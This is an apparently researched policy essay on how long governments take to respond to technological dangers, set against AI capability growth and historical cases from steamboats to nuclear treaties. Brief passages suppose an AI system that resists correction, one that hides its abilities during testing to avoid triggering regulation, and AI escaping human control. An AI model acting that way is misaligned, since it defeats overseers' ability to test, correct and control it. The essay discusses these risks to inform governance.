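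The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

This is good evidence that a government can act within hours when it already has the legal power and considers the matter urgent. It is weaker evidence about how governments would respond to alignment risk, because officials feared that people would misuse the model, and the order let Anthropic's American staff keep using and improving it.

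### How fast the technology moves

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put it at about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It was at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos in spring 2026.

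Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period measured. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have each since estimated about four months. At that rate, the horizon would double five times during a 20-month response lag, which is slightly shorter than New York's, and models could then do tasks 32 times as long. If lawmakers drafted a rule for models that could do one day's work, it would take effect when models could do more than six weeks' work.

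The table shows how much task length would grow during other lags.

| Lag | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (China's 2023 rules) | 2.5 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 months (California's SB 53) | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 20 months | 102 times | 32 times | 7.2 times |

A 32-fold increase in the length of tasks that models can complete can serve as a guide to how outdated a rule's assumptions may be by the time the rule applies. It does not necessarily mean that the models are 32 times as dangerous.

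METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its test contains few tasks that long, so a model's score can change a lot depending on whether it solves a handful of them. Harder tasks are expensive to add, because someone has to pay skilled people to do them first, and a single attempt at a month-long task takes a month. In March 2026 a correction to METR's method lowered recent results by up to 20%.

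The estimates could be too low or too high. A model that solves nearly every task in the test may be capable of much more than its score shows. But if Naam is right about real work, progress has been slower than the published charts show. A government that planned to act when the horizon reached a certain length might have no way to tell whether that had happened.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

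The most important date for governments is when AI can do AI research without people, because progress could then speed up while human oversight weakened. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement was about 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. OpenAI and Clark have an interest in seeming close to a breakthrough, but they also have the best view of the evidence.

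Outside forecasters tend to expect more time, although they answered a different question. As of July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in late 2032. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, and has said that recent benchmark results suggest its experts are substantially underestimating progress. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect decades.

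If the new Congress takes up a strong safety bill in January 2027 and moves as fast as California did with SB 53, the first duties would apply in January 2028, two months before OpenAI's target. At New York's pace they would apply in November 2028, and at the EU's in April 2031. All three dates would be early enough if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right. If OpenAI meets its target, only January 2028 would be early enough, and it would leave almost no time to correct mistakes.

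### A race between response and danger

We can compare the time governments take to respond with the time they have using a simple model. Suppose that an effective response takes three years on average, and that the point after which no rule can help arrives after four years on average. Each has the same chance of arriving in any month until it arrives, and neither affects the other. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

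Over 12 years, these rates would produce four responses for every three disasters, so the chance that the response comes first is 4/7, or about 57%. If governments halved their average response time to 18 months, there would be eight responses for every three disasters, and the chance would rise to 8/11, or about 73%. Doubling the average time available to eight years would have the same effect, because only the ratio between the two averages matters. In this model, a government that cannot legislate faster can raise its chance of responding first by the same amount by slowing AI down.

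Assuming constant rates overstates governments' chances of responding in time. It gives a law some chance of arriving next month, whereas real laws have to pass through several stages first. If the response always took exactly three years and everything else stayed the same, it would arrive in time only 47% of the time. The danger is also unlikely to stay constant, since it should grow as models become more capable.

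The two arrivals are not independent either, because a serious incident could bring the response forward, while fear of a rival could delay it and speed up development. The model also assumes that every response works. If a government gets only one attempt and has a 50% chance of choosing a rule that works, the original 57% falls to 29%, so on these numbers choosing the right rule matters at least as much as choosing it quickly.

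### The Collingridge dilemma

The drawback of acting sooner is that lawmakers know less. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from unpaved roads.

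SB 1047 is an example of AI legislation written with too little knowledge. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months of the legislature passing it, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its highly capable R1. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the comparison is not exact, but the cutoff would soon have been out of date, and changing it would have required a new bill.

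Winter and Bullock also cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping just before personal computers made most of the law irrelevant. They think the government did better by leaving the early internet alone. But mistakes about the internet could usually be corrected later. Collingridge's dilemma assumes that acting late is difficult but possible, which may not be true for an AI system that resists correction. This makes waiting for better information much riskier, but it doesn't help lawmakers decide what to write in the law.

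### Faster ways to make rules

One remedy is to rely on executive powers, which governments can use quickly, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. But executive actions can also be reversed quickly. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and in 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making this requirement permanent. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The proposal went no further after Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025.

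Executive powers are also easy to abuse. Before Mythos appeared, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Winter and Bullock see this as punishment for positions the company took in a contract negotiation. Because of the risk of abuse, they leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals, though they accept that an emergency might call for the same measures.

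A second remedy is delegated rulemaking, in which the legislature sets the aim and an agency fills in the details. An agency can update its definition of a frontier model without a new statute, and the European Commission can already change the EU's compute threshold in this way. But American agencies normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments, which often takes a year or more, and the Supreme Court has recently limited how much power Congress can delegate. Agencies also can't change some basic choices written into the law. The EU's law, for example, regulates models rather than companies, so developers and officials have to argue about when a modified model counts as a new one.

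Lawmakers can also write duties that begin only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law could require outside approval for further training once a model can carry out a month of AI research on its own. Legislators would debate the rule before an emergency, and companies would face no burden if the ability never appeared. But this approach works only if someone can test for the event, and METR's difficulties show how hard that has become. A model that hid its abilities during testing could also prevent the duties from taking effect.

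### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock describe a dilemma much like Collingridge's and propose preparing for regulation before deciding how strict it should be. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would be worth paying for, given its small chance of improving the outcome of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

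Winter and Bullock want governments to collect confidential reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, help secure them against theft and hire many more experts. They argue for starting now because recruiting people and building secure testing facilities takes years. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic struggle to hire because AI companies can pay many times as much. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

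Some people worry that regulators with new powers will look for excuses to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures mostly provide information, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. Those who fear a catastrophe worry instead that the plan does too little, because a government would understand the danger sooner but would still need to pass a law to stop it. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation may at some point no longer be enough, but they give no test for recognising that point.

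They also argue that no stronger plan is politically feasible. In April 2026 they said that a moratorium on data-centre construction had no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. That was still true at the national level in December, but November's local votes suggest that politics is changing faster than they expected.

Preparation would shorten the later steps of the response lag, when officials have to decide on a rule and carry it out. It would do less to speed up the step in between, when a legislature has to agree. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and even giving the American testing body a permanent legal basis would require another law. Many governments elsewhere have begun to build the capacity to evaluate AI, but Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the bodies set up to do so in the 20 jurisdictions they studied had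 the power to act on their findings.

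## How governments responded to earlier technologies

AI law is too new to show how long governments usually take to control a dangerous technology, but the records for some older technologies cover the whole period from the first deaths to a rule that worked. For every case, the table shows the time from when people widely recognised the harm to when the government adopted the first binding national rule that reduced it.

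| Case | Harm widely recognised | Rule adopted | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | October 1924, refinery workers die | 1973, limits on lead in petrol | 49 years |
| Cars, United States | December 1924, national safety conference | September 1966, vehicle safety act | 42 years |
| Steamboat boilers, United States | 1824, the *Aetna* explodes | August 1852, second steamboat act | 28 years |
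| Children's use of social media, Australia | About 2017, public alarm about teenagers | November 2024, minimum age of 16 | 7 years |
| Recombinant DNA, United States | July 1974, scientists warn of possible harm | June 1976, research guidelines | 2 years |
| Three Mile Island, United States | March 1979, partial meltdown | August 1980, emergency planning rule | 17 months |
| Thalidomide, United States | November 1961, doctors link it to birth defects | October 1962, drug amendments | 11 months |
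| COVID-19, Britain | January 2020, the WHO declares an emergency | March 2020, lockdown | 8 weeks |

Choosing the dates involves judgement. The lag for steamboats is 35 years if measured from Philadelphia's 1817 inquiry into an explosion to the 1852 act, but 14 years if measured from 1824 to the first federal act in 1838. Measuring only to a rule's adoption also understates the delay, because companies usually get time to comply. It is hard to show that some of the fast rules reduced any harm, since nobody has ever recorded a serious accident with recombinant DNA.

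### Steamboats and the law that did nothing

The steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. A House bill to investigate banning high-pressure boilers died soon after leaving committee. Congress doubted that it had the power to tell private companies how to build engines, or the knowledge to do it well. Voulgaris, in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, quotes an 1832 report to Congress that treated the choice between high and low pressure as outside its remit. Several states passed inspection laws from 1826 onwards. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws achieved almost nothing on rivers that crossed state borders, because they covered only travel within one state.

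In 1830, nobody understood why steamboat boilers exploded. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, recount that the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate after an explosion killed about 60 people on the *Helen McGregor* that year. The institute's researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that the water inside broke down into explosive hydrogen. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers learned of it.

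In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing between 136 and 151 people, and Congress passed its first steamboat act that July. The act required inspections but set no standard for them. Inspectors' only income was the $5 that boat owners paid them for each visit, and many hardly looked at the boilers. The act also made deadly negligence a crime, but prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine convictions, most of which ended in fines, according to The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018).

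After more than 700 further deaths in five years, Congress tried again in 1852. The new act created a federal inspection service, licensed engineers and capped boiler pressure. Inspectors had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Western steamboat owners supported the change, partly because the government would now pay for inspections.

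Langlois and colleagues estimated how both acts affected explosions per person-mile, controlling for the existing trend, the age of the boats and crowding. Their figures imply that the 1852 act cut this rate by about 65%, while the 1838 act had no detectable effect. But the rate had already fallen by 90% between 1825 and 1852 as builders improved pumps and gauges, and the researchers suspect that publicly funded research improved safety more than regulation did. Their estimate for the 1852 act relies on only eight years of data after 1852, though it fits the fact that only that act included a real test.

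### Cars and the "nut behind the wheel"

By December 1924, road deaths were such a crisis that the commerce secretary, Herbert Hoover, called a national conference, according to Roads & Bridges' *Not having impact*. Transportation History's *1924* (2021) reports that the conference recommended stricter driver licensing and better enforcement of traffic laws. In his *Address to the Third National Conference on Street and Highway Safety* (1930), President Hoover called the deaths a grave national concern, but recalled that an earlier conference had unanimously left the remedies to states and local communities.

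For four decades, safety campaigns concentrated on roads and drivers and ignored car design. The industry encouraged this. Weingroff (2021) notes in *A Moment in Time* that Ford advertised a car with many safety features in 1956, and that manufacturers concluded from its poor sales that safety did not sell. Blaming drivers postponed the question of whether a car could protect people who made mistakes.

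A scandal helped end the 42-year delay. About 49,000 Americans died on the roads in 1965, according to University of Delaware Library's *Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety*, and in November of that year the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed manufacturers. General Motors had investigators look for damaging facts about Nader's private life, and two men followed him into a Senate building. The company's president had to apologise at a televised hearing on 22 March 1966. The Senate passed the vehicle safety bill by 76 votes to 0 in June, and the House passed it by 317 to 0 in August. President Johnson signed it on 9 September, less than six months after the hearing.

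Cars, like steamboats, had been getting safer without federal rules. Deaths per mile driven fell by 70% between the mid-1920s and 1967, but by only 8% in the last ten years of that period. The total number of deaths kept rising before the act because Americans drove so much more. Deaths per mile halved between 1967 and 1987, although better roads, better emergency care and lower speed limits also helped.

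### Leaded petrol and social media

In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stops engines from knocking. Manufacturers suspended sales of leaded petrol until a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. The committee wanted further study as use grew, but the government left most of this research to the industry. For the next 40 years the leading expert was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the additive's makers.

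The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged Kehoe in 1965 with evidence that people had far more lead in their bodies than was natural. The Clean Air Act of 1970 then pushed carmakers towards catalytic converters. Lead ruins these devices, so a powerful industry now had a commercial interest in unleaded petrol. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency required petrol stations to sell it and told refiners to reduce the lead in other petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third.

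Australia was slow to regulate children's use of social media because the evidence was disputed and the companies were foreign. Researchers disagreed about whether the platforms made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers used them more. The companies set their own minimum age, usually 13, and barely checked users' ages. Earlier Australian laws dealt with particular harmful posts rather than with children's use of the platforms.

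Australia acted before scientists had settled the argument. In 2024 a state premier proposed banning children from social media, newspapers campaigned for a ban, and both main parties backed it with an election months away. Parliament passed the law about a week after the government introduced it, over the objections of many researchers. The law took effect only in December 2025, and nobody yet knows whether it has made children better off, so seven years is a minimum estimate.

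### Why some responses took months

The American drug regulator, the FDA, had never let thalidomide go on sale. From 1960, one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety evidence until the manufacturer withdrew its application. A 1938 law, passed after a toxic medicine killed about 100 people, allowed her to do this. But the manufacturer had given doctors some 2.5 million tablets, ostensibly for research. When the Washington Post reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill, based on hearings about high prices. Congress dropped most of the price provisions and passed the rest by October. The new law required the FDA's explicit approval for drugs, proof that they worked, and in most cases the consent of patients on whom they were tested.

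A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The plant released little radiation and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people fled. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, points out that a film about a very similar accident had opened 12 days earlier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could impose new requirements without waiting for Congress, and by August 1980 it had made emergency plans a condition of a reactor's licence. The industry moved sooner, founding an institute in December 1979 to inspect plants and compare their performance, because another accident at any company's reactor could have ruined every company.

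Governments that respond quickly can also regulate too much. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) says that safety oversight has made American reactors ten times as expensive to build. He attributes this partly to people blaming regulators for accidents but giving them little credit for cheap electricity or for the lives saved when nuclear power replaces coal.

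Recombinant DNA is the only case in the table in which people acted before any harm occurred. In July 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because the combined DNA might spread and cause cancer. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on conditions for resuming the experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these conditions into guidelines in June 1976. These bound only laboratories that received NIH funding, and Congress never passed a law to cover the rest.

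In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) attributes the success of the moratorium to a small community that agreed on the risks and kept to technical questions of safety. A later effort to restrain gene editing in human embryos involved more people, more money and deep ethical disagreements. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite rules against it. Other researchers had known of his plans but did not stop him.

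### COVID-19 and the cost of a week

Governments responded to Covid-19 quickly in some ways and slowly in others. China published the genome of the new virus on 11 January 2020 and locked down Wuhan on 23 January. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. Britain and the United States spent much of February restricting travel, struggling to expand testing and hoping to contain the virus, and most people there carried on as usual until the middle of March.

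After that, governments did things that had seemed impossible in February. Britain ordered people to stay at home on 23 March. Three days earlier, it had promised to pay 80% of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, and it was taking claims within a month. Congress was similarly quick, passing a relief package in March. Governments also paid for vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, and Britain approved one on 2 December, less than 11 months after scientists had the virus's genome. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. Korzekwa thinks that deliberately infecting volunteers could have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month, but medical ethics boards rarely allow it.

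Governments' speed in March did not make up for the time lost in February, because infections had been doubling every few days. If infections double every three and a half days, a week's delay leaves four times as many. Britain's official inquiry concluded in November 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, or 48% of the total. This estimate comes from a model and is open to dispute. The reduction is smaller than a fourfold difference in infections would suggest, partly because many people had begun staying at home before the government told them to.

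Exponential growth also makes a danger look small until shortly before it is overwhelming. Suppose the number of hospital patients doubles every three and a half days. Hospitals at 1% of capacity will be full in about 23 days, and hospitals at 10% will be full in fewer than 12. A government that waits until wards are crowded has lost most of its time to respond, so it has to act on the rate of growth while the numbers are still small.

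Nobody can measure the danger from AI as a percentage of a limit. But if it doubled every four months, like the length of tasks that models can do, it would take about 27 months to reach the limit from 1% and about 13 months from 10%. A law that took 22 months, like New York's, would be in time only if legislators began near 1%. Governments would have longer to respond to AI than they had with the virus, but they make laws much more slowly than they order lockdowns. Even a late lockdown brought infections down, but nobody knows of an equivalent for an AI system that has escaped human control.

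The pandemic is also a test of whether governments learn. An outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015. The country then changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency, and it approved a COVID test on 4 February 2020, when it had fewer than 20 known cases. This counts against Yudkowsky's law of continued failure, since a government that had handled one outbreak badly prepared well for the next. Britain's response fits the law better. Its scientific advisers recommended a short lockdown in September 2020, six months after the first lockdown, but ministers waited until November.

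### Technologies that people held back

Governments and scientists have sometimes stopped a technology instead of making it safer. Korzekwa summarises three case studies by his AI Impacts colleague Jeffrey Heninger on technologies that people delayed or avoided despite large benefits: nuclear power, trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). Geoengineering might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost $1–10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has blocked even small experiments.

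Scientists seem to have the most influence when a field is young. Research on geoengineering was close to taboo until Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, published a paper on it in 2006. The number of papers then rose more than twentyfold in two years. Limits on use can also slow development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and protest reduced construction around 1970 and companies had fewer chances to learn how to build them for less money.

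Korzekwa mainly doubts that anyone was strongly tempted to cool the planet. Society might gain trillions from a cooler planet, but no company could collect much of that money, whereas AI developers expect to make a great deal from AI. He also notes that AI is no longer a young field that a few senior scientists could steer, and that a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine.

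A 2022 essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, mentions a wider range of cases, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that scatter radioactive dust, and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He argues that people underestimate restraint because weapons that nobody built are much less well known than those that exist. Later writers may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked.

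These collections mostly offer leads rather than findings. Maas collected about 160 candidate cases and said that many needed much more analysis. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* separates the three cases it investigated from a longer list that AI Impacts has not checked. Maas also concedes that some projects ended because they looked too expensive or unlikely to work, and those cases are weak evidence about a technology that already earns billions.

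He also names conditions that helped restraint in the past and that he thought AI lacked in 2022: a long development period with nothing to sell, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. The polls and local votes of 2026 suggest that public aversion is now much stronger. The other two conditions are still missing. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues, more hopefully, that regulation can prevent an invention more easily than it can stop others from copying it. If so, a limit on future frontier models would be easier to maintain than a ban on the kinds that already exist.

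### The encryption mistake

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that the best precedent depends on what AI turns out to be like. If it is very dangerous, expensive to build and reliant on equipment that governments can track, nuclear controls are a useful guide. If it poses little risk, governments can leave most decisions to engineers and companies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he recommends the biologists' approach of building agreement through trusted scientific bodies.

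The US government restricted exports of strong encryption for national security reasons, but software crossed borders easily and determined users got it anyway. American companies lost sales to foreign rivals. They also built deliberately weak versions for export, and the option to use weak encryption was still causing security flaws decades later. A rule against copying trained AI models could fail in the same way. Rules on chips and data centres have better prospects, because these are physical things that inspectors can find and count.

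Vermeer also thought that a pause in AI research would fail without agreement on the risks, and noted that developers had ignored a 2023 open letter asking for a pause. By late 2026, several leading laboratories supported a joint slowdown, which is more agreement than he described. But these laboratories differ from the biologists of 1974, who had no products to sell and depended on public grants.

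### What AI shares with the fast cases

Comparisons like this rely on famous cases. The Option Space chose its examples partly because people who work on AI policy often mention them, and this section uses the same cases. A table of lags also leaves out harms that governments never dealt with, because those lags have not ended. The United States did not ban the last type of asbestos in use until 2024, many decades after doctors had linked asbestos to fatal lung disease, so a table drawn up in 2023 would have had no end date for it. The typical lag is therefore probably longer than the completed cases suggest. On the other hand, dangers that an agency quietly prevented rarely become famous, so the comparison probably misses some early responses too.

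Most of the older harms were also limited enough that governments could try again after a law failed. Congress's first steamboat law was ineffective, and boiler explosions killed hundreds more people before Congress passed a better law 14 years later. Korzekwa observes that the risk from most technologies grows with the number of units, so two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, regulation that worked as well as nuclear regulation would not be good enough for AI.

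Delay also did less harm because the technologies changed slowly. Steamboat engines had more or less reached their final form by 1840, so a pressure limit written in 1852 still made sense years later. Travel by steamboat and car became safer per mile while politicians hesitated. Of the cases in the table, only the virus grew rapidly more dangerous during the delay, and waiting a few weeks did the most damage in that case.

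AI shares several features with the fast cases. A handful of companies build the leading models, so a regulator would have about as few firms to watch as the nuclear commission did. People inside the field are giving the warnings, as the biologists did. Governments also have some of the necessary powers. The European Commission can already fine developers, and the US Commerce Department showed with Fable 5 that it can act on a particular model in an evening. But no American agency can keep a frontier model off the market until its maker proves it safe, the power Kelsey used to stop thalidomide.

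Far more money is also at stake in AI than was at stake in gene splicing in 1974, and experts disagree more about the danger. The largest difference is technical, because nobody yet has a test that clearly shows whether an AI system has the aims its developers intended. In 1852 an inspector could pump water into a boiler and see whether it burst, so a strict law could require boilers to pass that test.

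## How earlier international agreements came about

Congress could make American steamboats safer without the agreement of any other country. A national law on frontier AI would give less protection, because a system that escapes control abroad could still harm people at home. States have tried to limit shared dangers before, with results ranging from the near-total removal of a chemical to the secret violation of a treaty by one of its main signatories for about 20 years.

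### The bomb and the Baruch Plan

Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within months some saw that a bomb might be possible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their results secret, with limited success at best. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939 that Germany might build a bomb, and the American government eventually responded by building one itself. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American project continued.

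After Hiroshima, American officials feared the destruction of civilisation, according to Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021). In March 1946 a government report proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an amended version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added punishments that no Security Council member could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspections later.

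The plan failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union would have had to abandon its own bomb project while the Americans still knew how to build a bomb. The United States also weakened its case by testing two more bombs in the Pacific that July. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

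Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that the shock of the atomic bomb led people to take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive. A warning shot could do the same for proposals about AI. But in 1946 a recognised danger and a detailed proposal were not enough to produce an agreement, because one side would have been exposed whichever order the steps of disarmament were taken in.

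### From the Cuban crisis to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both superpowers more willing to bargain. In August 1963 they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Each side could detect the other's tests elsewhere with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

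The three countries stopped testing above ground, but the superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not sign, and France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

Governments began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. It let the five countries that had already tested a nuclear bomb keep their weapons in return for a promise to pursue disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. They also accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957.

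Boudreaux and colleagues think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Unlike the Baruch Plan, it required neither of them to give up its weapons first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adds that members accepted costly and intrusive inspections because they firmly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk.

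### How far the bomb spread

President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer notes that only ten countries have ever built them, although dozens could have, and that one of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal.

Six countries had probably built nuclear weapons by the time the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, about one every four years since 1945. Four more have built them in the 58 years since, about one every 14 or 15 years. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its weapons. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, is the only country known to have joined the treaty and then built a bomb.

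The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason that few countries have nuclear weapons. The weapons are expensive, and the United States protected many allies that might otherwise have wanted them. It also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end secret programmes. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme until after the Gulf War of 1991, partly because they mainly checked material that governments had declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger inspection agreement, but each country can decide whether to accept it.

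The nuclear powers have done much less to keep their own promise to pursue disarmament. They had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is far below the peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s, but the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026. Three months later the NPT's 191 members failed for the third review in a row to agree on a final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran.

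### Chernobyl and Fukushima

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. Within about five months of the explosion, states agreed on two binding conventions. One requires a government to warn others about an accident whose fallout could cross borders, and the other sets out how countries can ask for and give help.

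The Option Space attributes this speed largely to the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference called by its rivals. The agency had experts whom both sides trusted, and its staff knew how to draft treaties. The alternatives were worse. Any of five powers could block the Security Council, the General Assembly lacked nuclear expertise, and creating a new institution could have taken years.

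The conventions were also easy to accept because they did not require any country to close or rebuild a reactor, and every country gained from hearing about its neighbours' accidents. Five months may therefore be a reasonable guide to how fast states could agree to report AI incidents, given a suitable institution, but not to how fast they could agree to limit AI development.

The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. Most of the fallout drifted over the Pacific, and countries already had a duty to warn each other of accidents. That left safety standards, which were expensive to raise. Switzerland proposed a binding rule that would have required improvements to older plants, but in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration.

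The IAEA already existed in both cases, so having an institution did not guarantee a treaty. The agency could also use smaller accidents to build capacity. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but it led the agency to start offering voluntary safety reviews of nuclear plants in 1982.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers resisted wider limits for about a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two years after that report and 13 years after Molina and Rowland's proposal.

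Before the ozone hole made news, the UN Environment Programme had already spent years preparing for negotiations, and states had agreed on a framework treaty that set no limits on CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to profit from substitutes, but these cost more, so customers had little reason to switch unless governments restricted CFCs. Once DuPont switched from opposing restrictions to supporting them, President Reagan's administration could support a strong treaty despite its dislike of regulation.

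The Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Members tightened the limits as the science and the substitutes improved. They also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 they created a fund to help poorer countries comply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of this cooperation to scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and this kind of help.

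Every country has since joined, and the world has phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. In 2018, however, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards. Researchers detected the violation by measuring the air, without access to any factory.

### Biological weapons

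The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. It became possible partly because the United States no longer wanted them. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, after advisers argued that nuclear weapons already deterred attack and that germ weapons might give weaker countries a cheap way to threaten the United States. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its territory, and the convention did not require any.

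The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior Soviet scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

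States later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001. It argued that inspectors could expose commercial and military secrets and would fail to catch cheats, because vaccine factories and weapons factories use similar equipment. AI companies and governments could raise both objections to inspections of AI laboratories.

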